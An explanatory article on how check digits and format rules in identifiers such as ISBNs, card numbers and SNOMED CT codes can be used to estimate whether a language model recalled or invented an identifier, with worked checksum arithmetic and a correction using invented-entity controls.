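# Check digits and format rules in identifiers as tests of what language models recall

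## What a check digit can and cannot show about a model's answer

An identifier is a string that some authority assigns to one entity, such as a book, a bank account, a chemical substance or a court decision. Many identifiers contain a check digit, which is one or more characters that anyone can compute from the rest of the string by a public rule. The payload is the part that carries the assigned number, without the check digit. Identifiers also obey format rules, which cover the other requirements for a correct string, such as its length, its allowed prefixes and which parts must agree with each other. A program can test all this in microseconds without a database. This makes the test attractive for language models, because they write identifiers fluently whether or not they retained anything about them from training.

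A reader asked ChatGPT for anthologies of science-fiction stories in Spanish and got a list with publishers, years and ISBNs, the numbers that identify books. One title looked good, but the reader could not find it anywhere and wrote to the publisher. The publisher had no book of that title and had not published a science-fiction anthology in 25 years. The last digit of the ISBN, its check digit, was also wrong. The corrected number, 9788477028383, belongs to an edition of Henry James's *The Sacred Fount*.

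A program could have flagged that number before anyone wrote a letter. When the digits of a thirteen-digit ISBN are weighted alternately by 1 and 3, their total must be divisible by 10, and this total was not. In *AI-generated content in Wikipedia*, a talk at the 39C3 hacker congress, Schindler describes discovering this use of the rule by accident. He wrote a tool to find broken ISBNs in Wikipedia, expecting mostly typos, and also found passages that editors had pasted in from language models without declaring it. The tool alone cannot distinguish a typo from an invented number. The German Wikipedia contained more than 1,500 problematic ISBNs in October 2008, fourteen years before ChatGPT, and many of them had missing digits or a lowercase x instead of a capital.

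### Where the digits come from

A language model writes text in small pieces called tokens. At each step, it uses the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one. The model generates an ISBN the same way, a few digits at a time, without looking it up in a catalogue.

If a title appeared next to its ISBN often enough in the training data, the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) may retain the pair, and the model can recall the ISBN. If the weights do not retain a book's ISBN, the same process still produces digits. It starts with 978 because most ISBNs begin that way, adds a likely country and publisher, and fills the remaining places. The result is a guess, a string built from general patterns with no stored link to the entity. Guesses often have true parts. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) recounts an early finding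 that invented references frequently combined real authors' names with fictitious titles. Similarly, the anthology's ISBN was one digit away from a genuine number.

A model can also apply the public rule by guessing a payload, working out the sum and adding the digit that fits. The identifier then passes the check even though its payload is a guess. Finally, a model with a search tool or a database can look the identifier up, in which case a correct number is evidence about the tool, not about what the weights retain.

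Questioning the model is another way to test recall without a catalogue. In *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) asked the same model that had cited a reference direct and indirect questions about it. A model that has the work in its weights should also have its authors and contents, so poor answers suggest that the reference was invented. This method works for references with no number attached, but it takes several more queries per reference, while a check digit takes one sum.

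### Valid, issued, correctly matched

An identifier is valid if it passes the check digit and the format rules. It is issued if an authority has assigned it to an entity and a registry lists it. It is correctly matched if it is issued to the entity the model named. A program without a registry can check only whether an identifier is valid.

The anthology's ISBN, as ChatGPT wrote it, has an incorrect check digit. With that digit corrected, the ISBN is valid, but it is assigned to a Henry James book. The ISBN 0-00-322171-7, in the older ten-digit format, has a correct check digit, and 21 articles about castles in the German Wikipedia once cited it, yet no book has that number. The ISBN 9780747532699, given for *Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone*, has a correct check digit and does belong to that book.

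A test with medical codes shows how often models give a code that exists but is wrong. Born, Kambhatla and colleagues (2026), in *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies*, gave three models hospital discharge summaries and asked for codes from SNOMED CT, a large vocabulary of clinical terms whose numeric codes end in a check digit. The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, all since overtaken by newer releases. In one setting, the medical phrases were already marked, and the models had to write the code for each without any reference to consult. Between 14% and 19% of the codes did not exist in the current US edition. Among the codes that existed, only 35% (GPT-5.2), 52% (Opus) and 48% (Sonnet) were right for the phrase.

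Those last figures are probably somewhat harsh, because the reference answers come largely from the authors' own commercial software and a slightly broader or narrower code counts as an error. Even so, a large share of real codes were matched to the wrong concept, which a checksum cannot detect. Whether a code counts as "issued" also depends on the date. In the settings without lookup, roughly 4% to 5% of the distinct codes had once been current but were now inactive.

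### Why check digits exist

Check digits were designed to catch the errors clerks make when typing a number from a form, such as hitting a wrong key or swapping two neighbouring digits. In the 1960s the Dutch mathematician Jacobus Verhoeff collected such errors from his country's postal system and classified 12,112 of them, all in six-digit numbers. A single wrong digit accounted for 79%, and swapped neighbours (12 for 21) for another 10%. The rest were of rarer kinds: swaps across a digit (132 for 231), doubled digits that change together (11 for 22), mishearings such as "sixty" for "sixteen", and numbers with three or more digits wrong.

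Designers judge a scheme by how well it detects the two common errors, a single wrong digit and a swap of neighbouring digits. A plain sum of the digits detects any one wrong digit but no swaps, because order does not affect a sum. Weighting the positions differently detects most swaps. Verhoeff's 1969 scheme, which SNOMED CT uses, detects all errors of both kinds with one decimal check digit, which people had thought impossible.

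The features of a scheme that catch copying errors do not help detect invented numbers. A copying error produces a number close to the true one, and a good scheme makes the close neighbours of a valid number invalid. A wholly invented number has no true original, so it passes whenever its check digit happens to fit. The chance of that depends only on how many values the check digit can take. Verhoeff's scheme lets through 1 invented number in 10, the same share as a plain sum of digits. The check digit of a ten-digit ISBN has eleven possible values (ten digits and X) and lets through 1 in 11. The two check digits of an IBAN, the international bank account number, let through about 1 in 97. This chance pass rate is the most important property of a scheme for testing what a model recalled.

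### From pass rate to recall rate

Suppose a model answers many requests for identifiers, all of one kind, without tools. A share r of its answers comes from recall, and all of those are valid. The remaining share, 1 − r, consists of guesses, and each guess is valid with probability 1/m, where m is the number of values the check digit can take. The share of valid answers, v, is then

v = r + (1 − r)/m

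Moving 1/m to the left gives v − 1/m = r(1 − 1/m), and so

r = (v − 1/m) / (1 − 1/m)

Epidemiologists have long used a more general version of this formula to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test; Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives it for a case closer to the present one, where a language model marks answers as good or bad and makes mistakes in both directions. The true share is (p + q₀ − 1)/(q₀ + q₁ − 1), where p is the share of positive results, q₁ the probability that a true case tests positive and q₀ the probability that a false case tests negative. Setting q₁ = 1, since recalled identifiers always pass, and q₀ = 1 − 1/m gives the formula above.

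If m = 10 and 55% of answers are valid (v = 0.55), then r, the share of answers that came from recall, is 0.45/0.9, or 0.50. The probability that the model recalled a randomly chosen valid answer is r/v = 0.50/0.55, or about 0.91.

A valid check digit is much weaker evidence of recall when recall is rare. If the model recalls only 5% of the identifiers, then out of 1,000 answers, 50 come from recall and 950 are guesses, of which 95 pass by luck. Of the 145 valid answers, 50 came from recall, or about 0.34, so a valid answer is probably a lucky guess. Only the base rate differs from the previous example, in which a valid answer was nearly trustworthy.

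A stronger checksum largely fixes this problem. With m = 97, about 10 of the 950 guesses are valid by chance, which brings the total to about 60 valid answers, and the probability that a valid answer came from recall rises to 0.84. The table gives this probability for three chance pass rates and three values of r.

| Chance pass rate | r = 0.05 | r = 0.20 | r = 0.50 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 10 | 0.34 | 0.71 | 0.91 |
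| 1 in 11 | 0.37 | 0.73 | 0.92 |
| 1 in 97 | 0.84 | 0.96 | 0.99 |

On these assumptions, an invalid answer is always a guess, whatever r is, so a failed check is far better evidence about a single answer than a passed one.

Small samples also add noise to r. With 100 answers and v = 0.55, the 95% interval for r runs from about 0.39 to 0.61. With 100 answers and v = 0.145, the interval includes zero, so it is unclear whether the model recalled anything. If the observed pass rate is below 1/m, r is negative, which may be due to chance in a small sample but means that an assumption is false in a large one.

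### Four ways the estimate fails

The derivation made four assumptions, each of which can be wrong: models do not calculate check digits, guesses satisfy the check-digit rule only by chance, a recalled string belongs to the entity in question, and every digit of a recalled string is correct.

Computed check digits distort the estimate the most. If a model recalls 5% of the identifiers and correctly computes the check digit for half of its guesses, then with m = 10 a guess passes with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.55, and v is 0.5725. The formula returns r = 0.525, more than ten times the true value of 0.05.

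Whether a model computes the check digit depends on how it answers. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) found that models with little or no reasoning before the answer did very well on addition and poorly on multiplication, and that reasoning models spent 5,000 to 30,000 tokens on a single calculation. In *AI-rithmetic* (2026), most models made a noticeable number of errors when adding two 20-digit numbers. The exception was Gemini 2.5 Pro with code execution, which usually ran a short Python script. A check digit needs only a dozen or so small products and a sum, which is much less work than either of those tasks. A model that reasons at length or runs code can do this calculation, although *Spec2Weights* (2026) proves a limit on learning checksums of the card-number type from examples alone. Born and colleagues allowed their models only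 a very short scratchpad, and the great majority of the invalid codes had a wrong check digit, so the models were evidently not calculating it.

Guesses can also be non-random with respect to the rule, which can push the estimate either way. *Benford's Curse* (2025) links a bias towards some digits to numerical hallucination, but that bias need not change the pass rate. If the guessed payloads vary enough for every check digit to be required equally often, a model that always ended on 7 would still pass 1 time in 10. The pass rate can change when the payloads are related to real numbers. A complete ISBN copied from another book always passes, while a real ISBN with one digit wrong always fails, because the scheme is designed to detect that error.

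The SNOMED CT results may contain an example of the latter. Born and colleagues report the share of distinct codes that do not exist in the US edition and the share that break the rules. The two shares are nearly equal across the nine settings without retrieval. For Sonnet with the phrases marked, for instance, 52.5% of the distinct codes did not exist and 51.5% broke the rules. About 0.6% to 4% of the non-existent codes obeyed the rules, whereas chance should have produced 10%.

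Near copies of real codes would explain the shortfall, but so would a code space in which many of the possible codes are already in use. A typical code such as 73211009 has eight digits. The last is the check digit and the two before it mark the type of component, which leaves five digits and fewer than 100,000 payloads. The vocabulary is large (the annotations used to train the authors' software cover 380,588 codes, of various lengths), so a guess that passes the check has a fair chance of matching an existing code, in which case it is not counted as non-existent. GPT-5.2 also sometimes answered with codes from another medical vocabulary, LOINC, which fail the SNOMED CT rules even when they are real. The figures do not separate these explanations, but they do show that 1/m is a poor estimate of how often a model's invented codes are valid but non-existent.

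A checksum tests only the string, so real identifiers of the wrong entity make r too high as an estimate of the share of correct answers. For Sonnet, with the phrases marked, 80.7% of all codes existed, so at least that many were valid, and the formula with m = 10 gives r of at least 0.785. The share of correct codes was 38.8%. Much of the difference may be a kind of recall in which the weights retained the string but lost, or never had, its link to the right concept.

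Lookup shows the same problem more starkly. Born and colleagues had the models extract phrases themselves, then either write a code for each phrase from memory or choose one from five candidates that a search had retrieved. With retrieval, the share of codes that existed rose to nearly 100%, with Opus and Sonnet inventing one code each and GPT-5.2 none. But precision, the share of answers that agreed with the reference, fell from 68–72% to 16–20%. Many of the retrieved codes were near misses in meaning, and retrieval did better than memory on a score that gives credit for closeness.

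The last assumption fails when a model recalls an identifier but gets one digit wrong. The whole string is then invalid, and the formula wrongly counts it as a guess. *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation* (2025) graded the references that a model produced as completely correct, partly invented or completely invented, so its middle grade can include references recalled imperfectly. A check digit test has only two results, valid and invalid. If half the answers come from recall and one in ten of those contains an error, v falls from 0.55 to 0.50 and the estimate from 0.50 to 0.44. This error is usually smaller than the others.

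### Asking about things that do not exist

Computed check digits and non-random guesses have one thing in common: they change the probability that a guess is valid. Call that probability g. Instead of assuming g = 1/m, a tester can measure it by asking the model for the identifiers of things that do not exist, say 200 invented books. No correct number exists for the weights to retain, so every answer is a guess, and the share of valid ones estimates g. This is the invented-entity control. The corrected formula is

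r = (v − g) / (1 − g)

In the example where the model worked out half of its check digits, the control would be about g = 0.55. With v = 0.5725, the formula gives 0.0225/0.45 = 5%, which is the true value.

The control removes the bias but makes the estimate less precise. With 200 answers about real books and 200 about invented ones, the standard error of r in this example is about 0.11, so the true value of 5% can't be distinguished from zero. If g were 0.10, the same numbers of answers would give a standard error of about 0.04. If a model reliably calculates its check digits, g equals 1 and the test gives no information about recall.

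*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies a similar method to the grading of AI output. It estimates a judge model's two error rates on cases with known answers and puts them into the Rogan–Gladen formula. Invented entities supply the known negatives, which make up half of such a calibration set. The method's known weakness also applies to this grading. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) shows that errors from a badly matched calibration set grow as the formula's denominator shrinks, and that using one calibration for several models can bias the comparison between them. Each model should therefore have its own control run, and a model that can execute code should be able to do so during that run.

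The invented entities also have to resemble the real ones that the model does not know. If a title is obviously a joke, the model may refuse, or may treat the request as a game and make up a number in an unusual way. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026), which tests invented entities in general, has a useful design for this. It pairs 50 questions about invented entities with 50 about real ones. A harder test separates names that sound made up ("Karvistan") from plausible inventions (the "Treaty of Valmora"), and includes real but odd-sounding names such as Vanuatu to catch false alarms. For identifiers, the plausible kind is the one to use, and the invented books would have the same sorts of authors and publishers as the real sample.

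Prompt wording also affects how often models guess. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) includes questions for which no correct citation exists. On these, models fabricated a citation in 61% of cases when the prompt hinted at citations and in 68% under a control prompt of the same length. Permission to abstain lowered fabrication on every type of question, so it removes some guesses from the sample, probably not at random. Both halves of the test therefore need the same prompt wording, and v and g should both be shares of the answers given.

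The control with invented books cannot detect slips in recalled numbers or real numbers given for the wrong entity, because an invented book has no true number to get wrong or confuse with another. Finding these errors requires a registry. Someone has to look up the valid answers to see which entities they belong to, and compare the invalid ones with the true numbers to find those that are one digit off. People who use such checks to oversee a model's output can limit this work to a sample.

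## Card numbers: can a network learn a checksum from examples?

A model that calculates check digits can turn guesses into valid identifiers, so the test's value depends on when language models can do this calculation. Payment cards are a convenient case because their rule is short and public, and because the numbers are private, so a model should have few to recall apart from those that leaked into its training text. Learning the rule from the numbers alone looks very hard, but current models can easily apply it from a description, at least when they can write out the steps or run code.

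### The Luhn rule

Hans Peter Luhn, a scientist at IBM, devised the rule in 1954 and patented a hand-held mechanical device that applied it. Canada's social insurance numbers and US health care provider identifiers also use the rule.

Payment companies publish specimen card numbers, such as 6011 0009 9013 9424, for testing software. The payload of this number is its first fifteen digits. The first step in finding the check digit is to double every second digit of the payload, starting with the last and moving left, and to subtract 9 from any result above 9. The other digits stay as they are.

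| Payload digit | 6 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Counts as | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 9 | 4 | 4 |

The second row adds up to 46. The check digit is whatever brings the total to the next multiple of 10, so here it is 4. To test a complete number, a program adds the check digit unchanged and checks whether the total (50) is divisible by 10.

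Doubling and subtracting turns the digits 0 to 9 into 0, 2, 4, 6, 8, 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9. Each result occurs once, so changing any single digit spoils the total and the rule catches the error. The rule also catches every swap of two different neighbouring digits except 0 and 9, which doubling and subtracting leaves unchanged. Swapping the specimen's seventh and eighth digits, 0 and 9, gives 6011 0090 9013 9424, which also passes. A made-up number passes 1 time in 10.

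### Why fifteen digits out of sixteen reveal nothing

In *Spec2Weights*, a preprint of November 2026, Bhattacharjee and colleagues ask whether a network can find this rule from examples labelled valid or invalid. Their theorem assumes that the digits of a number are random and independent, with all ten values equally likely at each position. Let h(d) be 1 if the number d is valid and 0 if it is not, let A be any set of positions that leaves out at least one, and let d_A be the digits at those positions. Then

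P(h(d) = 1 | d_A) = 1/10

Seeing some of the digits, even all but one, does not change the probability that the number is valid. If we fix every digit except one of the unseen ones, that digit's contribution to the total takes each remainder modulo 10 once as the digit runs through its ten values. Exactly one of the ten values therefore makes the number valid, whatever the other digits are.

A network that handles fifteen digits of a card number perfectly and ignores the sixteenth does no better at checking the number than one that ignores them all, so training has no partial success to build on. Most tasks that networks learn well are easier because partial solutions help. For example, a spam filter that has learned one suspicious word already does better than guessing, and training can improve it from there.

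The gradient result makes this more precise. Gradient descent, the usual way to train a network, repeatedly calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the average error, then adjusts the weights to reduce it. In a family of schemes that resemble Luhn's but double different positions, if two schemes agree in at least one position and differ in k, the covariance between "valid under one" and "valid under the other" is exactly 0.05 × 0.2^k, while each has a variance of 0.09. With k = 5, the covariance is 0.000016, so knowing whether a number is valid under one scheme tells you almost nothing about whether it is valid under the other.

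Now take a collection C of such schemes that all agree in one position, while any two differ in at least a share δ of the n positions. For squared error, the variance of the gradient across the collection is at most

G² (0.09/|C| + 0.05 × 0.2^(δn))

where |C| is the number of schemes and G² is an upper limit on the mean squared size of the gradient of the network's output. For any fixed δ below one half, |C| can grow exponentially with the length of the number, and then both terms in the bracket shrink exponentially. At any given setting of the weights, the gradient is therefore nearly the same whichever scheme produced the labels, and it gives training very little to go on in finding the right one.

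The size of the variance at sixteen digits is less clear. A numerical check with 64 schemes gave a bound of 0.0071 and an estimated variance of 0.0000023, which was about the level of the sampling noise. The check confirms that the bound holds, but it could not measure the true variance.

### Ten million examples, and one description

The training experiment used a small network with 160 inputs (ten for each of sixteen digits), one hidden layer of 192 units and two outputs, valid and invalid. Each run trained on 10.2 million fresh numbers, balanced between valid and invalid. Of the invalid numbers, 40% had a wrong check digit, 40% had one changed digit and 20% had two neighbouring digits swapped. The researchers tried twelve combinations of learning rate, width and weight decay. They also tried a curriculum that began with only the last two digits varying and worked up to all sixteen.

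Nothing helped, and accuracy stayed between 49.3% and 51.0% across three final runs and every kind of test number, where chance is 50%. The researchers then trained on uniformly random digits with squared error, as in the theorem. The network scored a valid number above an invalid one with probability between 0.499 and 0.503, which is again chance level.

The same network can implement the rule exactly. A Claude model received a plain-language description of the Luhn rule and the fixed architecture, and wrote a program that set every weight without any training data. The resulting network classifies all 10^16 sixteen-digit strings correctly. The running total for sixteen digits can only lie between 0 and 144, so a program proved this in about a tenth of a second by following 145 states instead of running the network on every string. Testing on a sample would have been much less reliable.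 When the researchers broke 51 copies by altering a single weight in each, a test on 20,000 random strings missed 12 of them.

*Spec2Weights* acknowledges that this comparison is lopsided, because the model was given the rule while gradient descent had only data. But it does show that the difficulty lies in finding the weights, since one hidden layer is enough to compute the Luhn rule and training on examples failed to find weights that do it.

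### From small classifiers to language models

None of the trained networks was a transformer, the architecture behind current language models. The theorem also concerns a family of schemes, while the networks were trained on only one, so their failure is consistent with the theorem but not implied by it. A better training recipe might succeed. The researchers had previously claimed that gradient descent could not learn to recognise a valid Sudoku grid, but withdrew the claim when longer training reached 100% accuracy. The Luhn networks stayed at chance after similar tuning, so that result is more reliable than the Sudoku one was, but it still applies only to the training recipes tried.

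Transformers can learn long modular sums, where the answer is the remainder after dividing the total by a fixed number, the modulus. *Making Hard Problems Easier with Custom Data Distributions and Loss Regularization* (2024) trained transformers to add sixteen numbers modulo 257. With standard training, only 1.3% of answers were off by at most 0.5% of the modulus, compared with 99.8% with modified training.

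The main trick was to fill many of the training examples with zeros, so that the sum wraps around the modulus less often. Kikuchi, Masuya and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Large-Scale Modular Addition with an Auxiliary Modulus*, leave the inputs alone and train part of the time on a larger modulus, which also reduces the wrapping. With eight numbers, a modulus of 31 and 100,000 examples, their transformer got 89.1% of answers exactly right, while one trained with the zero-filling method failed to learn. They also report that without some such help, the training error does not fall within a practical amount of computing. Nobody arranges the card numbers or ISBNs in web text to make their checksums easy to learn, so a language model is unlikely to pick up the rule from the numbers alone. An exception might be groups of numbers that share a long prefix. If only two or three digits vary, a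 model could memorize the small table of check digits.

A language model writing a number also differs from a classifier with a digit missing, because it writes from left to right and has all the earlier digits when it reaches the last one. Those digits determine the check digit. *Number Cookbook* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes models, such as GPT-4 and Llama 3, whose software splits long numbers into three-digit tokens from the left. Sixteen unbroken digits become five of these tokens and a single digit, so the check digit gets its own token. The independence result still applies to learning the rule, since any fourteen payload digits leave all ten check digits equally likely, but it does not prevent a model that already has the rule from applying it.

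Language models have learned the Luhn rule. Their training text includes explanations, worked examples and code, and one website of programming examples has the Luhn test in 160 programming languages. Models can also handle schemes that they cannot have seen. *Spec2Weights* generated ten new check-digit schemes with random moduli between 7 and 13, random multipliers and random digit tables. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote an exact network for all ten at the first attempt, without being allowed to test them. Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller open model, managed nine. Both models wrote Python programs that built the weights, so the results are evidence that they understood the rules but don't show whether they could do the arithmetic unaided.

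### Remainders without written steps

Without code or written reasoning, a model has to compute the check digit inside the network to make a guessed card number valid. The closest published measurements cover remainders and sums in general.

Yang and colleagues asked models for the remainder of one whole number divided by another and had them answer directly. With six-digit numbers, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o was right 1% of the time and Qwen2-72B 3%. With seven digits, both scored zero. These questions are much harder than Luhn's last step because the divisor usually had several digits. Luhn's divisor is 10, so the remainder is just the last digit of the total.

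Research on how models add suggests that this step may take little extra work. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, studied how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as which month comes six months after August. When the offset was no longer than one cycle, the model was right 82% of the time for months and 97% for hours, yet it could not do explicit arithmetic modulo 7, 12 or 24. It computed the ordinary sum (6 + 8 = 14), then converted it to February. It represented the sum as repeating signals with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, even though months repeat every 12. A signal with period 10 encodes exactly the last digit of a sum. Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, likewise found separate groups of neurons for the units, tens and hundreds digits, and could change one digit by interfering with its group.

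A checksum modulo 10 suits the way these models add, but one modulo 11 or 97 does not. Feucht and colleagues looked only at sums of two numbers, though, and computing a card's check digit means adding fifteen terms, about half of them doubled. The model also has to keep track of which digits to double. With three-digit tokens, these alternate between the outer two digits of one token and the middle digit of the next. Yang and colleagues found that GPT-4o could pick out the digit at a given position in short numbers, but was right only about 20% of the time in numbers of 61 to 100 digits, and a sixteen-digit card number is closer to the short ones.

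GPT-4o is also more than two years old, and models have since become better at calculating without writing out their reasoning. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, from December 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45% of a set of fairly easy competition problems this way. It solved 51% when irrelevant text, such as a row of counting numbers, was placed between the question and the answer. Earlier work had found no such gain in models released before 2024. A model that can do this may well be able to add fifteen small numbers, so the old failures on remainders are weak evidence that a current model cannot compute a Luhn digit silently.

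A model that can calculate a check digit may not do so unless asked. The medical codes in Born and colleagues' test are still the best evidence that models do not routinely calculate check digits while answering ordinary questions. Those codes use Verhoeff's scheme, which is more intricate than a weighted sum, so a model might do better with Luhn's.

### With written steps or code

Even a weak model does much better when it writes out the steps. Yang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to follow a written procedure, and it got 67% of six-digit remainders right, compared with 8% when the same model was trained to answer directly. Following the procedure took about 17 times as long per answer. For a Luhn digit, the procedure is fifteen short lines with a running total that never exceeds 135. A current reasoning model should rarely get it wrong, and with code execution the calculation is trivial.

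Whether a model checks a result depends a good deal on the prompt. *When Tools Lie* (2026) describes a Claude Sonnet agent that had to find 84 × 86 + 16 modulo 19, using a calculation tool that the experimenters had rigged to return 0. The sum is 7240, so the correct remainder is 1. Without further prompting, the agent submitted 0. When prompted to reflect on the result, it worked out in writing that 19 × 381 is 7239, one less than 7240, and corrected its answer. In another run, it could have called a verifier but did not, and it gave the remainder as 0 even though it had correctly written down 7240. This is a single logged problem, but it shows that a model may not do a calculation even when it can.

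A program can verify an identifier's check digit correctly every time, so there is no reason to rely on a model's judgement instead. *The Validation Gap* (Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025) examined how four small models detect arithmetic errors such as 5 + 8 = 16. The models relied heavily on middle-layer components that compare the numbers in the text with one another, before later layers had finished computing the correct sum. Accuracy ranged from about 60% for the weakest model to 99% for one specialised in mathematics. Larger models may work differently.

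### When a valid check digit still counts

If a guess passes the check with probability g, a valid answer multiplies the odds that the model recalled the number by 1/g. A valid answer is therefore the strongest evidence of recall when the model cannot compute the check digit.

To keep g low, the tester has to switch off code execution and search. Written reasoning must be off too, including any hidden reasoning before the visible answer, because a model can easily do fifteen additions in a few hundred tokens. It is also sensible to ask for the number without a long preamble, since even irrelevant text can give a recent model room to calculate.

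None of this rules out silent computation, so the tester still has to measure g. The control with invented entities does this under the conditions of the real test. The tester can run a simpler check first by giving the model 200 random payloads, with the same settings, and asking for the missing last digit. Guessing would get about 20 right, usually between 12 and 28. A score in that range is reassuring, because a model that cannot produce the digit when asked outright is unlikely to calculate it while answering another question. A score of 100 would be a warning, but it would not prove that the model also calculates when asked only for a book's ISBN, which the tester can determine only with the invented books.

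## ISBNs: two checksums on one book

Books suit a recall test better than payment cards because their ISBNs are public. Shops, libraries and bibliographies list the ISBN next to the title, so the pair may appear thousands of times in a model's training data for a bestseller and never for an obscure monograph. Many books also have two forms of their ISBN, an older ten-digit one and a newer thirteen-digit one, each with its own check digit.

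### The parts and the arithmetic

The numbers 0-306-40615-2 and 978-0-306-40615-7 are two forms of one ISBN.

| Part | Ten-digit form | Thirteen-digit form | Meaning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prefix | none | 978 | marks a book in the barcode system for goods |
| Registration group | 0 | 0 | English-speaking countries |
| Registrant | 306 | 306 | the publisher |
| Publication | 40615 | 40615 | one edition of one book |
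| Check digit | 2 | 7 | computed from the rest |

A national agency gives the publisher a registrant number and a block of publication numbers, and the publisher hands these out to its books.

For the ten-digit form, the first nine digits get the weights 10 down to 2:

0×10 + 3×9 + 0×8 + 6×7 + 4×6 + 0×5 + 6×4 + 1×3 + 5×2 = 130

The check digit must bring the total from 130 to a multiple of 11. The next multiple is 132, so the digit is 2. When the check digit would be 10, publishers print an X.

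In the thirteen-digit form, the weights alternate between 1 and 3:

9 + 7×3 + 8 + 0×3 + 3 + 0×3 + 6 + 4×3 + 0 + 6×3 + 1 + 5×3 = 93

Here the total has to be a multiple of 10, so the check digit is 7.

Both rules catch any single wrong digit, but they differ on swaps. Swapping two digits a and b changes the total by (a − b) times the difference between their weights. In the ten-digit form, both factors are between 1 and 9 in size, and since 11 is prime, their product is never a multiple of 11. The rule therefore catches a swap of any two different digits, however far apart they are. In the thirteen-digit form, neighbouring weights differ by 2, so the total changes by 2(a − b), which is a multiple of 10 whenever the digits differ by 5. Swapping the neighbouring 6 and 1 in the example gives 978-0-306-40165-7, which still passes, while the same swap in the ten-digit form gives 0-306-40165-2,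 which fails. If digits were random, the newer rule would miss one in nine swaps of different neighbours. It also misses every swap of two digits with one digit between them (132 for 231), because those positions have the same weight. The designers accepted this because the new number had to fit the existing barcode format, which has no room for an X.

### Asking for both forms

The ISBN-10 and ISBN-13 of a book share nine digits, which determine both check digits. A model that guesses all nine and both check digits gets a valid ISBN-10 about 1 time in 11 and a valid ISBN-13 1 time in 10. The two remainders are almost independent, so both are valid about 1 time in 110, which is slightly stricter than the two check digits of an IBAN. If a model recalls 5% of the ISBNs and guesses the rest, the probability that it recalled its answer is 0.34 given a valid ISBN-13 and 0.85 given a valid pair.

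The joint test only works for ISBNs that begin with 978, since those that begin with 979 have no ten-digit form. The training text must also have contained both forms. Books from 2005 and 2006 are probably the best candidates, because publishers were advised to print both during the changeover to thirteen digits. If the model recalls only one form of a book's number, it has to calculate or guess the other check digit, and the book will usually fail the test. The estimate therefore covers only books for which the model recalls both forms.

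It is better to ask for the two forms in separate conversations, because within one answer the model can copy the nine digits from the first form to the second. In separate conversations it has to produce the digits twice, so agreement is some further evidence of recall, although a model can also make the same guess twice.

The registrant part allows another test, because published ranges fix its length. In group 0, registrants from 229 to 368 have three digits, so 0-306-40615-2 is correct and 0-3064-0615-2 has a misplaced hyphen. Without hyphens, this test catches almost no wrong guesses for English-language books, because the ranges cover every number in group 0 and more than 99% of those in group 1.

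A stricter test checks whether the registrant number belongs to the publisher the model named, using the International ISBN Agency's free register of over a million publisher prefixes. But a large publisher uses the same prefix on hundreds or thousands of books, so a model can easily have learned the prefix without learning any one book's ISBN. Passing this test is good evidence that the model knows the publisher's prefix, but much weaker evidence that it knows the book's ISBN.

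### Editions, misprints and old books

An ISBN belongs to an edition, so the hardback, the paperback and the e-book of one novel all have different numbers. A German edition of *Emil und die Detektive* for language learners has five ISBNs, one each for Denmark, the United States, Sweden, the United Kingdom and Germany. A popular book can therefore have many correct ISBNs, and a grader who accepts only one will mark a model wrong for recalling any of the others.

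Occasionally two books share a number. Scholastic used 0-590-76484-5 for a *Ninja Gaiden* novel in 1990 and again for *Wacky Laws* in 1997. Some publishers have also printed ISBNs with wrong check digits. The Library of Congress usually tags these as "Cancelled ISBN", and the international catalogue WorldCat often lists the book under the faulty number. If a model recalls such a number, its answer fails the check, so an invalid answer is not always a guess. These cases are probably rare enough to ignore in a large sample, but they matter to anyone judging a single answer.

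Old books often have no ISBN. The British forerunner of the system dates from the mid-1960s and the ISBN itself from 1970, so an earlier book has a number only if someone reissued it. In one example collected by Wikipedia's editors, a chatbot cites page 12 of Barry Goldwater's *The Conscience of a Conservative* (1960) for a remark about Edmund Burke. The book is real, but a search of an online copy for "Burke" finds nothing. A checksum program can't test this citation because it has no ISBN.

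### Why nobody should repair a failed check digit

Recomputing the last digit of an ISBN that fails its checksum makes the number valid but not necessarily correct. In any thirteen-digit number that fails, each of the ten digits after 978 has exactly one other value that would make the checksum work. Ten valid numbers are therefore one digit away, and recomputing the check digit picks one of them. If the error was a single mistyped digit, equally likely to be any of the ten, this restores the true number 1 time in 10. If the number was a guess, the result is still a guess, but it now passes the checksum, so the only sign that something was wrong is gone.

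Software can accidentally turn an invalid ISBN into a valid one. To convert a ten-digit ISBN to thirteen digits, a program drops the old check digit, puts 978 in front and computes a new check digit. If it doesn't test the old digit first, the invalid 0-306-40165-2 becomes the valid 978-0-306-40165-7. Anyone using the check as evidence should run it on the string exactly as the model wrote it, and keep that string.

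### How Wikipedia uses the check

Wikipedia's citation templates display a warning when an ISBN has a wrong check digit. As of June 2026, Wikipedia's page on signs of AI writing describes an invalid checksum as "a very likely sign that an ISBN is incorrect" and adds that invalid ISBNs "can be indicators of hallucinated references".

The page also contains two ISBNs, one that passes the test and one that fails. ChatGPT cited a textbook on electric circuits with the number 9780470521571, which passes. The editors objected to that citation because it has no page number, which makes the claim hard to verify. A draft article, "Caligomos Art", gave 979-8-987654321-0, whose long middle part counts down from 9 to 1. That number has fourteen digits, so it fails on length alone.

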